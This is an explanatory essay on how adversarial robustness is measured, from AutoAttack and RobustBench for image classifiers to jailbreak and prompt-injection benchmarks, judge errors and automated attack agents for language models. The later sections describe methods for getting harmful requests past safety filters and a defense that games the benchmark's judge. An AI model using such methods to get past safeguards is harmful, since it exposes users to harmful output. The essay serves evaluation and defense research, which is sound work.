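A test with several attacks needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose a classifier gets 100 test images right before any attack. Attack A breaks images 1 to 40, and attack B breaks images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60 percent accuracy, so the average is 60 percent. Together they break images 1 to 70, which leaves 30 percent. A real attacker can try both and needs only one to work, so 30 percent is the better estimate of robust accuracy.

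Adding a useless attack also inflates the average. If attack C never succeeds, including it raises the average to 73 percent but leaves the worst-case figure at 30 percent.

Croce and Hein's results for the network by Xiao and colleagues show how much the pooling method matters. The first two attacks left 40.0 and 32.3 percent accuracy, FAB succeeded on no images and left 79.3 percent, and Square Attack left 20.4 percent. The average is 43 percent. Pooling by the worst case gives 18.5 percent, lower than any single attack achieved, because the gradient attacks succeeded on some images that Square Attack missed.

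The DEEPSEC benchmark instead averaged each defense's robustness across attacks. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) explains that a score of 60 percent means that an attack chosen at random in two steps would fail 60 percent of the time. The attacker first picks a threat model, with a 50 percent chance of a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, a 45 percent chance of a limit on the ℓ2 distance, and a 5 percent chance of a limit on how many values change, and then picks a random attack of that type. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. For color photographs, DEEPSEC gave its highest average score to a defense that earlier attacks had shown to be less robust than Madry and colleagues' adversarial training under every distance measure.

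Besides averaging, another problem was that DEEPSEC created its altered images by attacking an undefended model, then showed the same images to every defended model. This measures whether attacks on one model carry over to another, although the DEEPSEC paper described the test as white-box. Tramèr and his co-authors found that even the best attacks that rely on carrying over typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of 50 percent robustness or less. AutoAttack avoids this problem by attacking each model directly.

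Carlini also examined the code for four attacks and one defense, and found mistakes in all five. On handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported that one simple attack succeeded 30 percent of the time, while Carlini's version succeeded 66 percent of the time on the same model. In one DEEPSEC result, attackers even did worse when they could make larger changes. DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its simple attack 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, enough to make many of the comparisons between attacks meaningless.

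DEEPSEC had a shared platform, common metrics and a fixed procedure, but its rankings were still wrong. When everyone uses the same implementation of an attack, a single mistake affects every score instead of one paper's. Critics also have only one piece of code to check, which is how Carlini could refute so many results in a two-page note. Whether a fixed attack improves on designers' own tests therefore depends on the attack's quality. The evidence for AutoAttack's quality is its results on dozens of models, not its status as a standard.

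### Restrictions on entry and a warning flag

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, their public leaderboard. To keep the test reliable, they accept only classifiers that meet three conditions.

- The gradient must not be zero for most inputs. A classifier that first rounds its inputs, for example, can have a zero gradient almost everywhere, which leaves gradient attacks with nothing to follow.
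- The classifier must be deterministic. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and if the answer to the same image can change from one run to the next, robust accuracy itself needs a new definition.
- The classifier must not solve an optimization problem each time it processes an image, as some defenses do to clean up the input. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

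These conditions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described: missing or incorrect gradients, random gradients, and gradients that shrink or grow out of control over a long computation. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these types usually make attacks harder to carry out without making the classifier much more robust.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets all three conditions, as it did with the network by Xiao and colleagues. They had reported 52.4 percent accuracy under attack for the version that Croce and colleagues tested, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 percent. Square Attack lowered the result by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had run, a sign that those attacks had missed adversarial examples. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting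 points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack had corrected most of the overestimate in the published figure, but its own figure was still more than twice the result of a simple adaptive attack.

After this experience, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack issue a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The leaderboard marks such entries as possibly unreliable, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, including adaptive attacks from outside researchers. When they described the system, the Xiao network was the only entry with a warning. For the three top-ranked models at the time, the best known attacks had brought accuracy at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's figure. That suggests AutoAttack works well on models of this kind, although the additional attack in those tests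 was another gradient method, so the tests would not have revealed a weakness common to both.

The absence of warning signs is weak evidence that a defense is sound. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five signs of obfuscated gradients, one of which is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat passing all five checks as proof that a defense was sound. They conclude that the checks can't prove this, especially for defenses that use randomness.

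### What the restrictions leave out

The entry rules exclude whole classes of defense, some of which might work, and Croce and colleagues concede that this may bias the leaderboard. They acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, and on their project page they describe the excluded types as generally weak, except for defenses with provable guarantees, which sometimes rely on randomness. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, and several of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and his co-authors examined were detectors.

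So far, the rules don't seem to have excluded a strong defense. The seven defenses with obfuscated gradients in 2018 mostly had the features that the rules now exclude, and attacks designed by hand broke them. Croce and Hein had also adapted AutoAttack to random classifiers, mainly by averaging over repeated runs. In all nine of their tests on these classifiers, accuracy was lower than published, by more than 10 points in seven. The rules exclude random classifiers because no standard attack on them is reliable enough, and a classifier might survive one only by exploiting the attack's weaknesses.

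A weak defense can still contain a useful idea. One of the thirteen defenses deleted random pixels from each image and filled them in again before classifying it. Its designers had reported about 35 percent robust accuracy for the version without adversarial training, and adaptive attacks reduced this to between 13 and 15 percent. But when Tramèr and his co-authors attacked the underlying classifier without the random step, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10 percent, which they found remarkable for a network that had never trained on attacked images. They took this as some support for the designers' view that training on incomplete images makes classifiers more robust. A leaderboard that excludes random defenses would not have revealed this.

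The restrictions also limit what we can conclude from the rankings. Croce and colleagues note that the best entries are all variants of adversarial training. This could mean that adversarial training is the best approach, or that it produces the kind of classifier the rules allow. The results of hand-designed attacks favor the first explanation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), reviewing a decade of such attacks, still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, although it takes a lot of compute for large models and protects poorly against kinds of change not used in training. But that evidence comes from outside the leaderboard, which could not have settled the question by itself.

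The alternative is to accept every kind of defense and rely on experts to attack each one. An earlier website, RobustML, did this, but Croce and colleagues report that outside evaluations did not arrive often enough to keep it up to date. A fixed attack needs no volunteers, so every entry receives at least one competent test. The rules make this possible by limiting which defenses can be entered, which seems reasonable as long as nobody treats a defense's absence from the list as evidence against it. Croce and colleagues say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests become available, and will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes one way to find a replacement, which is to have a program choose which attacks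 to combine instead of a person.

### Automatic attacks on language models

Language models have had no equivalent of AutoAttack, partly because no formula determines whether a reply is harmful. Carlini explains that researchers instead searched for prompts that made the reply begin by agreeing to the request. This search sometimes works, but when it fails, another prompt might still succeed. Carlini also considered that text might be easier to defend than images, because an attacker has far fewer inputs to choose from, but thought defenses would still be harder to test.

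Automatic attacks have improved a great deal in 2026. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write attack algorithms. An agent receives a library of more than 30 published attacks with their scores, proposes a new algorithm, tests it with a fixed amount of computation, and uses the result to design the next one.

In one experiment, the agent developed its algorithms directly against its target, a safety filter from OpenAI. Its best algorithm got 80 percent of a set of harmful requests past the filter, compared with 48 percent for the best existing algorithm. This is an automated adaptive attack, which Tramèr and his co-authors had thought impossible to do comprehensively. In the other experiment, the agent developed its algorithm on three unrelated models, which it tried to force to produce random strings of text. That algorithm then succeeded in all 50 prompt injection tests against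 a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically to resist such attacks. The best earlier automated method, with its settings carefully tuned, succeeded in 82 percent. A minimum test needs a single procedure that works on defenses it was not designed for, and the new algorithm comes close because it had never been adjusted to the model it attacked.

*Claudini* recommends that designers run such a search on every new defense as the "minimum bar" for evaluation. Anyone comparing the results would have to allow for luck, because two separate runs against the safety filter produced quite different algorithms, with success rates of 75 and 80 percent. Agents without the library of earlier attacks did much worse. The algorithms need access to the model's gradients, and most of the progress came from recombining known techniques. For image defenses, the same paper cites a benchmark on which the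 best agents broke 75 percent of the defenses written as practice exercises but only 21 percent of real published ones.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections by having it compete with models that learned to resist them. GPT-Red doesn't need gradients, since it can send attempts to the target model and revise them after seeing the replies. It succeeded in far more scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition than the human contestants had, whereas earlier comparisons had usually favored people. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better in general, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it doesn't produce.

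GPT-Red also shows why a strong attacker isn't automatically a good minimum test. Wallace and colleagues used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, then had it attack GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, which they had kept out of training. Fewer than 4 percent of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 may have become more robust in general, or it may have become familiar with the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to use, and only testing with a different attacker could distinguish these explanations. Results also varied across fixed sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all the replayed human attacks from the competition, but only a little more than half of the attacks in some sets of attacks and tasks held back from training.

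Other results from 2026 suggest that automatic attacks still miss a lot. *SoK* (2026) compared jailbreaks and found that the most effective ones mostly relied on human insight or multi-turn conversations. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing automatic attackers fail on many of the harmful requests they try when limited to a budget practical for large-scale testing. *AutoPI* (2026) applies the logic of worst-case pooling to prompt injection. A test that leaves out one way of writing an injection can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the ones it includes.

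AutoAttack became a credible minimum test because it took little compute, needed no tuning, and had given accurate results on dozens of models from different laboratories. No attack on language models has yet met all these conditions. Prompt injection is probably the closest, because a program can often check whether the attack worked, and an unadjusted algorithm from *Claudini* has already defeated a hardened model.

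## Shared code, models, prompts and judges

Running AutoAttack on a classifier requires access to that classifier. Croce and Hein could not obtain some defenses, so nobody knows how far the published figures for those defenses would have fallen. Cases like this motivate the reproducibility argument for benchmarks. If a new defense scores 5 points higher than an old one and a later team cannot rerun the old test, the team can't tell whether the difference came from a better idea, different settings or a bug, so it can't reliably build on the result.

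Rerunning a test on an image classifier requires the trained model, the attack code, and the test images. Rerunning one on a language model also requires the attack prompts, the settings used to generate the replies, and the judge used to classify them as harmful or not.

### The Model Zoo

To enter a classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard, designers must publish a paper about it and send Croce and colleagues the checkpoint, the file of trained parameters. The RobustBench team then runs AutoAttack itself, so a designer's mistake in running the attack can't affect the score. Designers who have run AutoAttack themselves can get a temporary entry without sending the checkpoint, but the team marks it as unverified and may delete it later.

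The team also collects checkpoints, with their designers' permission, in a public library called the Model Zoo, which held more than 80 models when Croce and colleagues described it. A researcher can load any of them with two lines of code. Previously, even someone who had the checkpoints could spend a long time making them work together, because designers used slightly different architectures and rescaled input images differently.

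The library gave researchers more models to test new attacks on. Before, they had commonly used models from just two groups, one of them Madry and colleagues. On Madry and colleagues' classifier for color photographs, the best and second-best attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points, which is weak evidence that one is better in general. An attack may also end up suited to the one or two models everyone tests it on.

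The library also let researchers study robust classifiers as a group. Croce and colleagues measured how closely each classifier's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy. The average mismatch was 4 percent for an ordinarily trained classifier and 21 percent for the robust ones, most of which were underconfident. Later researchers used the same models to test attacks and to study other properties. This work depended more on having the models in one place than on the ranking, although the ranking helped show which models were worth having.

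### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten papers on attacking language models and found at least nine different test setups. The papers also rarely compared the same attacks. HarmBench offers a common setup built around 510 "behaviors", which are harmful things an attacker might want a model to do. An image accompanies 110 of them, and a supporting text accompanies another 100. One behavior, for example, supplies a voter's personal details and asks for an email persuading her of a false story about election fraud. One of the researchers briefly searched the web for answers to a sample of behaviors, and found them for about half of those from two older collections but for none of the HarmBench behaviors with a supporting text.

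In a HarmBench test, the attack produces prompts for each behavior, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply carries out the behavior. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models this way. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model had poor robustness against at least one attack. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. These patterns would have been hard to see in papers that each tested a few attacks under their own conditions.

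While building their benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the reply alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percent. Testers limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may write, and earlier papers had not agreed on a limit. Many of those papers used a program that searched the reply for set phrases. If such a program counts any reply without an apology as a success, then a reply that starts to comply but later apologizes and stops will count as a success only when the limit cuts it off before the apology. Mazeika and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens and trained a judge that depends less on reply length.

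*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller set of 100 harmful behaviors and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for a business model for a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. To catch defenses that work by refusing almost everything, *JailbreakBench* flags any defense that refuses more than 90 percent of the harmless requests.

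JailbreakBench also stores "artifacts": the attack prompts, the model's replies, the judge's verdicts, and details such as the attack's settings and number of queries. Later teams can check a claimed jailbreak without rebuilding the attack. Researchers had often withheld their prompts for fear of misuse. Chao and colleagues argue that most attack code is already public, that search engines provide most of the information the prompts extract, and that developers can train models to resist the stored prompts. They showed the prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them.

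JailbreakBench accepts any attack and standardizes the behaviors, target models, settings and judge, because its designers expect good attacks to differ from one defense to the next. The need for reproducibility is not a reason to require everyone to use the same attack, since an adaptive attack is just as reproducible as AutoAttack if the attacker stores the prompts.

With two standards, some results are again hard to compare. JailbreakBench cuts replies off at 150 tokens by default and uses a different judge from HarmBench. For the same gradient-based attack on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Mazeika and colleagues measured a success rate of 31.8 percent on HarmBench, and Chao and colleagues measured 3 percent on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures for this attack mainly to harder behaviors and a stricter judge. Each result may be reproducible,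 but a researcher who compared one from each benchmark would learn almost nothing about the defenses.

### Errors at each stage of a test

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) identify problems at every stage of a test, from the choice of requests to the final verdict. They argue that the combined noise can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly.

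The collections of requests are small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. With JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, the interval for a 50 percent success rate is roughly 40 to 60 percent. If researchers tested two attacks on separate samples of 150 requests, the success rates would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing both attacks on the same requests helps, because the easy and hard cases are then the same for both, but halving the width of the interval still takes four times as many requests.

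The attack code may contain bugs. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the same group, corrects several. Many attacks search directly for a sequence of tokens, but a real attacker can only type text, and the model's software may divide that text into different tokens where the attack string meets the rest of the prompt. The attack then works only inside the researcher's program. Earlier toolboxes, including HarmBench's, missed this problem because they checked the attack string separately. The new toolbox checks the whole conversation, which ruled out additional candidates in 94 percent of 3,000 attack runs. With the same model, requests and attack method, this and other corrections to the handling of tokens raised the success rate by up to 28 percent, so the faulty code had made the models look safer than they were.

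As with DEEPSEC, sharing the code spread the fault, but it also let another team find and correct it.

The settings used to run a model also affect test results. *AdversariaLLM* notes that a model trained to resist attacks with one system message (standing instructions that come before the conversation) may look less robust when tested with another. Even a tester who copies every setting may get different replies. To save time, testers often have a model process several prompts together. With randomness switched off, the replies should match those the model gives when it processes each prompt alone. *AdversariaLLM* reports that a Llama model's replies matched only 19 percent of the time with a widely used library and 71 percent with the toolbox's own code. Some models' software also inserts the current date into the prompt, so a test may give different results on another day.

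The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. If a judge wrongly favors one model, collecting more replies will make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge practical reasons for many of these shortcomings, such as the expense of human labels and of running attacks on thousands of requests. Shared tools reduce these costs for each team. They can also prevent the effects of coding errors or unreported settings from being mistaken for scientific results, though they don't make a small collection of requests larger.

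### What should count as a success

A common judge matters because papers with different judges may be counting different things. Many early tests counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that these tests greatly overstate how well jailbreaks work, compared with human verdicts. A reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless because it is vague, wrong or off topic. This happens partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. When the researchers rewrote requests the way jailbreak methods do, the model became significantly worse at answering them.

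The StrongREJECT judge checks whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A full-length but empty answer therefore scores low. Some scoring choices are still arbitrary. For example, the copy of the judge's instructions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a rule to give the higher score when undecided between two.

HarmBench's judge, by contrast, counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if its answer doesn't work. If the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, code that doesn't run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety measures from its abilities. Otherwise a model could score well on safety just by being bad at programming. StrongREJECT measures willingness and ability together. A shared judge makes results comparable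 only on what it measures. HarmBench's rule seems better for comparing safety training across models of different ability, and StrongREJECT's for estimating the harm a jailbreak could do today.

For copyrighted text, HarmBench uses a program to check whether the reply contains the protected passage, so scoring doesn't depend on intent. Few other harms can be tested this simply.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judges on two collections of replies and found that the choice of judge can materially change conclusions about whether jailbreaks succeed. StrongREJECT performed consistently well on both collections. Judges that break the question into parts seemed better at distinguishing real from apparent compliance. All the judges did worse on the collection that left out refusals and kept mainly ambiguous replies.

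### How judge errors change a ranking

To choose a judge for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with replies and added 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones. Three experts labeled the jailbreak replies and agreed with one another about 95 percent of the time. The team then compared six judges' classifications with the human labels. In the table, a false alarm is a harmless reply that the judge classified as harmful, and a miss is a harmful reply that it classified as harmless.

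| Judge | Agreement with people | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

HarmBench's judge had outperformed all competing judges on its designers' own validation data, but here it came fourth, largely because it wrongly flagged many of the harmless examples. A judge's accuracy depends on the replies it assesses, which change with every new attack and model.

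An error rate of around 10 percent can reverse a ranking. Let t be the true share of attacks that succeed, m the share of real successes that the judge misses, and f the share of safe replies on which it raises a false alarm. The measured success rate is then

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

Suppose the judge misses 10 percent of real successes on two models, A and B. Attacks succeed 10 percent of the time on model A, and the judge wrongly counts 5 percent of A's safe replies as successes. In every 100 attempts, it catches 9 real successes and adds 4.5 false ones, so A scores 13.5 percent. Attacks succeed only 5 percent of the time on model B, but the judge wrongly counts 12 percent of B's safe replies as successes, perhaps because B discusses a harmful topic at length before declining. It catches 4.5 real successes and adds 11.4 false ones, so B scores 15.9 percent and looks less safe than A, even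 though attacks succeed half as often on B.

The same judge scored both models, so using a standard judge did not prevent the reversal. If the false-alarm rate had been 5 percent on both models, B would have scored 9.25 percent and the ranking would have been right. Equal error rates distort the scores but keep the order, provided the judge is better than chance. A benchmark's designers therefore need to know how often the judge errs on each model and attack in the comparison, not just its average error rate. If they measure those rates using human labels, they can solve the formula for t and recover the true figures of 10 and 5 percent.

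Judges seem to err at different rates on different models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the replies could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording alone could skew judges' preferences by up to 98 percent when they compared the safety of different sources. A model that often apologizes could look safer for that reason alone. Combining several judges into a jury helped, but the best juries were still sensitive to apologetic wording.

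The largest of these audits is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which people labeled 6,642 replies from four open models under five attack methods, including plain requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four common judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. That result is not directly comparable with the 90 percent agreement in the table above because, to save labor, people labeled only replies that an automated judge had already flagged. This removed plain refusals and other easy cases.

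Hard cases matter a great deal, though, when an attack gets many tries. One of the five methods, best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, independently of one another, an attack with 10,000 tries would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false success even if the model never fulfilled the request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

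The correction multiplies each measured rate by the share of flagged replies that people agreed were harmful. In the example above, that share is two thirds for model A and 28 percent for model B, so the corrected scores are 9 and 4.5 percent. This restores the right order, but both scores are a little too low because the correction does not add back the successes that the judge missed. The audit could not measure those misses because people labeled only flagged replies.

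Two other remedies in the audit are to require several flagged replies before counting a success, and to keep only requests that judges assess reliably. Keeping 41 of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70 percent. This narrows the test, however, and some of the discarded requests may concern harms that are important and hard to recognize.

### A defense that contains the judge

A defense can also exploit the judge's errors. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), an earlier version of the position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, describes a defense that runs the benchmark's judge on every reply and blocks whatever the judge calls harmful. This defense gets a perfect safety score by construction, but every harmful reply that the judge misses still reaches the user. With the miss rate in the worked example, an attacker would receive 10 percent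 of the harmful replies while the benchmark reported no successful attacks.

JailbreakBench forbids attacks and defenses from using its judge, and reserves the right to check stored replies by hand and flag entries with many false positives. HarmBench recommends keeping the judge for final scores separate from any judge an attack used while searching. These rules stop exact copies of the judge but are less effective against a filter based on a similar model, because judges tend to fail on the same replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was 54 percent accurate overall, but only 17 percent accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong. A defense with a different judge inside it could therefore still look better than it is without breaking the rules.

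Publishing the judge makes it easier to exploit, since people designing defenses can study and copy it. A secret judge would be harder to exploit, but nobody outside could check its errors or rerun an old result. Having human labelers check a sample of each defense's replies avoids that choice, but it costs money, and the sample has to include replies that the judge labeled safe.

### Models that change without notice

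Both benchmarks use open judges, which anyone can download and keep. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as Llama-3-70B did, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama because GPT-4 was expensive to query and its owner could change it. Mazeika and colleagues likewise warn that a company may alter a closed model without telling anyone, or withdraw it within a year. Old scores would then come from a judge that no longer exists.

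The same problem affects the models under attack. A well-known hand-written jailbreak succeeded on 90 percent of JailbreakBench's behaviors against the open model Vicuna and on none against two GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against this prompt. Such a patch protects users, but a researcher who fails to reproduce an earlier paper's result can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the model had changed. Schwinn and colleagues add that an outsider can't tell whether a patched model has become more robust or has only gained a filter for the published attack.

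They advise academics to concentrate on open models, and note that making even models with about 7 billion parameters robust remains unsolved. For closed models, they suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period, which would let others check results during that time. Testing only open models would leave out many of the systems people use, so a one-time test of a closed product can still be a worthwhile security check, even if nobody can repeat it a year later.

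### Should reviewers reject attacks without open code?

Shared tools can't make results comparable if few people use them. *AdversariaLLM* reports that researchers have made limited use of earlier toolboxes and often write their own code for each paper. To change this, Schwinn and colleagues advise reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no open implementation or do not belong to an established framework. They also advise reviewers to ask for each new defense to be tested against a broad set of well-documented attacks, not just the latest one.

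One objection is that this would penalize new attacks. Every attack is outside the established frameworks when someone invents it, and an adaptive attack on one particular defense may never belong in one. A reviewer who applied the advice strictly could reject the kind of test that exposed most of the weak image defenses. Schwinn and colleagues call adaptive attacks crucial, so they presumably don't intend this.

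Of the two conditions in their advice, open code is much easier to meet than inclusion in a framework. An attack's inventor can release the code on the day of publication, while inclusion takes time and depends on other people. Without the code, nobody can tell whether an attack is better or just benefited from a lucky setting or a faulty judge. Inclusion makes sense as a condition for the baseline attacks that every defense should face, but not for additional attacks that show a defense to be weaker than its designers believed, because one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whatever software produced it.

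Even the requirement to publish code should allow exceptions. A jailbreak that a person found by trial and error has no code to publish, but the attacker can store the prompts and replies, as JailbreakBench allows. An attack on a widely used product may be dangerous to release before the company has fixed the problem, so the attacker could give the prompts and replies to the company and the reviewers first and publish later. Either way, someone other than the attacker can check that the attack worked.

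## Public leaderboards as a record of progress

Speech recognition is the best-known precedent for the claim that shared tests speed up a field. The statistician David Donoho, following the linguist Mark Liberman, tells the story in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). In the 1960s, the engineer John Pierce attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition as unscientific, and the US government largely stopped funding it. When the defense research agency DARPA began funding this research again in the 1980s, it made teams compete on common tasks. For each task, competitors built systems from public training data, and a referee scored the systems on test data the competitors had never seen.

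In Liberman's experience, error rates on such tasks fall by about the same percentage each year until they reach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the gain comes from many small improvements. A common test lets teams detect and build on an improvement of 1 percent, which nobody could detect reliably if every team used its own recordings. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), Donoho attributes the speed of recent machine learning to the combination of shared data, shared code and public scores. A newcomer can run the best existing system, change one thing and quickly learn whether the change helped.

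We can't tell from this history how much of the progress came from common tasks. Computing power, data and funding grew over the same decades, and nobody ran the same field without common tasks for comparison. Speech recognition had no opponent, since recorded speech doesn't change to defeat a better recognizer. In robustness research, the referee has to attack the system, so the score depends partly on how good the attack is. RobustBench also lacks the sealed test data Donoho describes, because anyone can download its test images.

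### RobustBench's scores since 2018

The longest record in robustness research is RobustBench's ranking of models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, with each color value changed by up to 8/255. The table shows the main increases in the top score. The dates are when the papers came out, because the leaderboard opened in 2020 and scored older models afterwards.

| Paper published | Robust accuracy | Main features |
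|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | Standard adversarial training |
| Mid-2019 | 53.08% | A loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy |
| Late 2019 | 59.53% | Extra photographs without labels |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Extra photographs and a much larger network |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Better ways of varying the training pictures |
| Mid-2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic pictures from a better generator |
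| Late 2023 | 71.07% | A redesigned network |
| Mid-2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic pictures and a still deeper network |

These scores are comparable because the RobustBench team measured them all with AutoAttack. In a table of the designers' own figures, the 2019 record would have been the 68.7 percent that Zhang and Xu reported for a model that later scored 36.5 percent under AutoAttack. The 66.56 percent of March 2021 would then have looked like a decline.

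The top score rose by 22.5 points in the three years to March 2021 and by 7 points in the next three. It has not risen since. In April 2026, the newest entries in the ranking still dated from 2024, and in June *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the 73.71 percent model as number one. The ranking doesn't show why. Higher scores may have become too expensive, researchers may have moved to language models, or people with better defenses may have stopped submitting them.

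### Which ideas the ranking identified

A leaderboard ranks whole systems, which usually differ in several ways at once, so the ranking alone doesn't show which difference helped. Some entries differ in only one main respect, though, and comparing them is more informative.

Extra data made a large difference. In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues got 57.14 percent from a large network without additional photographs and 65.87 percent from the same network with them. A year later, they replaced the additional photographs with 100 million synthetic pictures and got 66.10 percent from a network of the same type. The quality of the synthetic pictures seems to matter too. A medium-sized network trained on those 100 million pictures reached 63.38 percent, while in 2023 Wang and colleagues got 67.31 percent from a network of the same type with 20 million pictures from a better generator. Other details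 of the training may also have differed.

Larger networks helped too. With the same 100 million images, Gowal and colleagues' small, medium and large networks scored 58.50, 63.38 and 66.10 percent. All of these ideas improved adversarial training rather than replacing it. The record holder's accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 87.14 percent in 2018 to 93.68 percent in 2024, so the gains in robustness didn't require giving up ordinary accuracy.

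MeanSparse, an operation that designers add to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals, looked successful only under AutoAttack. It raised the 73.71 percent model's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28 percent, which would have been a new record. But an attack that approximates the added operation when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 73.10 percent, slightly below that of the unmodified network. On another network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07 to 72.08 percent, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94 percent. The same pattern appeared in RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

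RobustBench ranks models by their lowest recorded accuracy under any attack, so MeanSparse never took first place. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack column instead and named the MeanSparse model the most robust of the 98 defended models listed. The correct record therefore depended on an attack outside the standard test.

The common procedure is still useful for comparing methods whose scores differ only slightly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies a low-compute form of adversarial training that sometimes collapses partway through. It follows an existing benchmark's procedure exactly, so it can use the published scores of earlier methods without rerunning them. Its method reached 50.45 percent over four runs (standard deviation 0.20 points), 0.46 points better than the strongest earlier fast method.

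Even a minor change in procedure can produce a difference that large. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on a quarter of the images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Together, these changes raised its scores by about 0.5 points compared with the leaderboard. Comparisons within the paper are still fair, because it retested the older models in the same way. But anyone who compared its scores with the leaderboard's could mistake the change in procedure for half a point of progress.

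### How far the score could rise

The current leader came out of an attempt to explain why the problem was still unsolved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, the formula is

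L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss on test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but E remains. In the full version, E and B depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and better images lower E.

The formula suggested that the previous record holders had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with less than a third as many parameters on more data, using about the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59 percent, about a point more than the larger network. With more computation, they then reached 73.71 percent.

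They also used the formula to estimate how far scaling could go. It predicts a plateau near 90 percent, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic pictures. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than they used for the record model. They estimated that 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time would need 3,000 years to do this. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the models they trained, which all used one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could change how much computation is needed.

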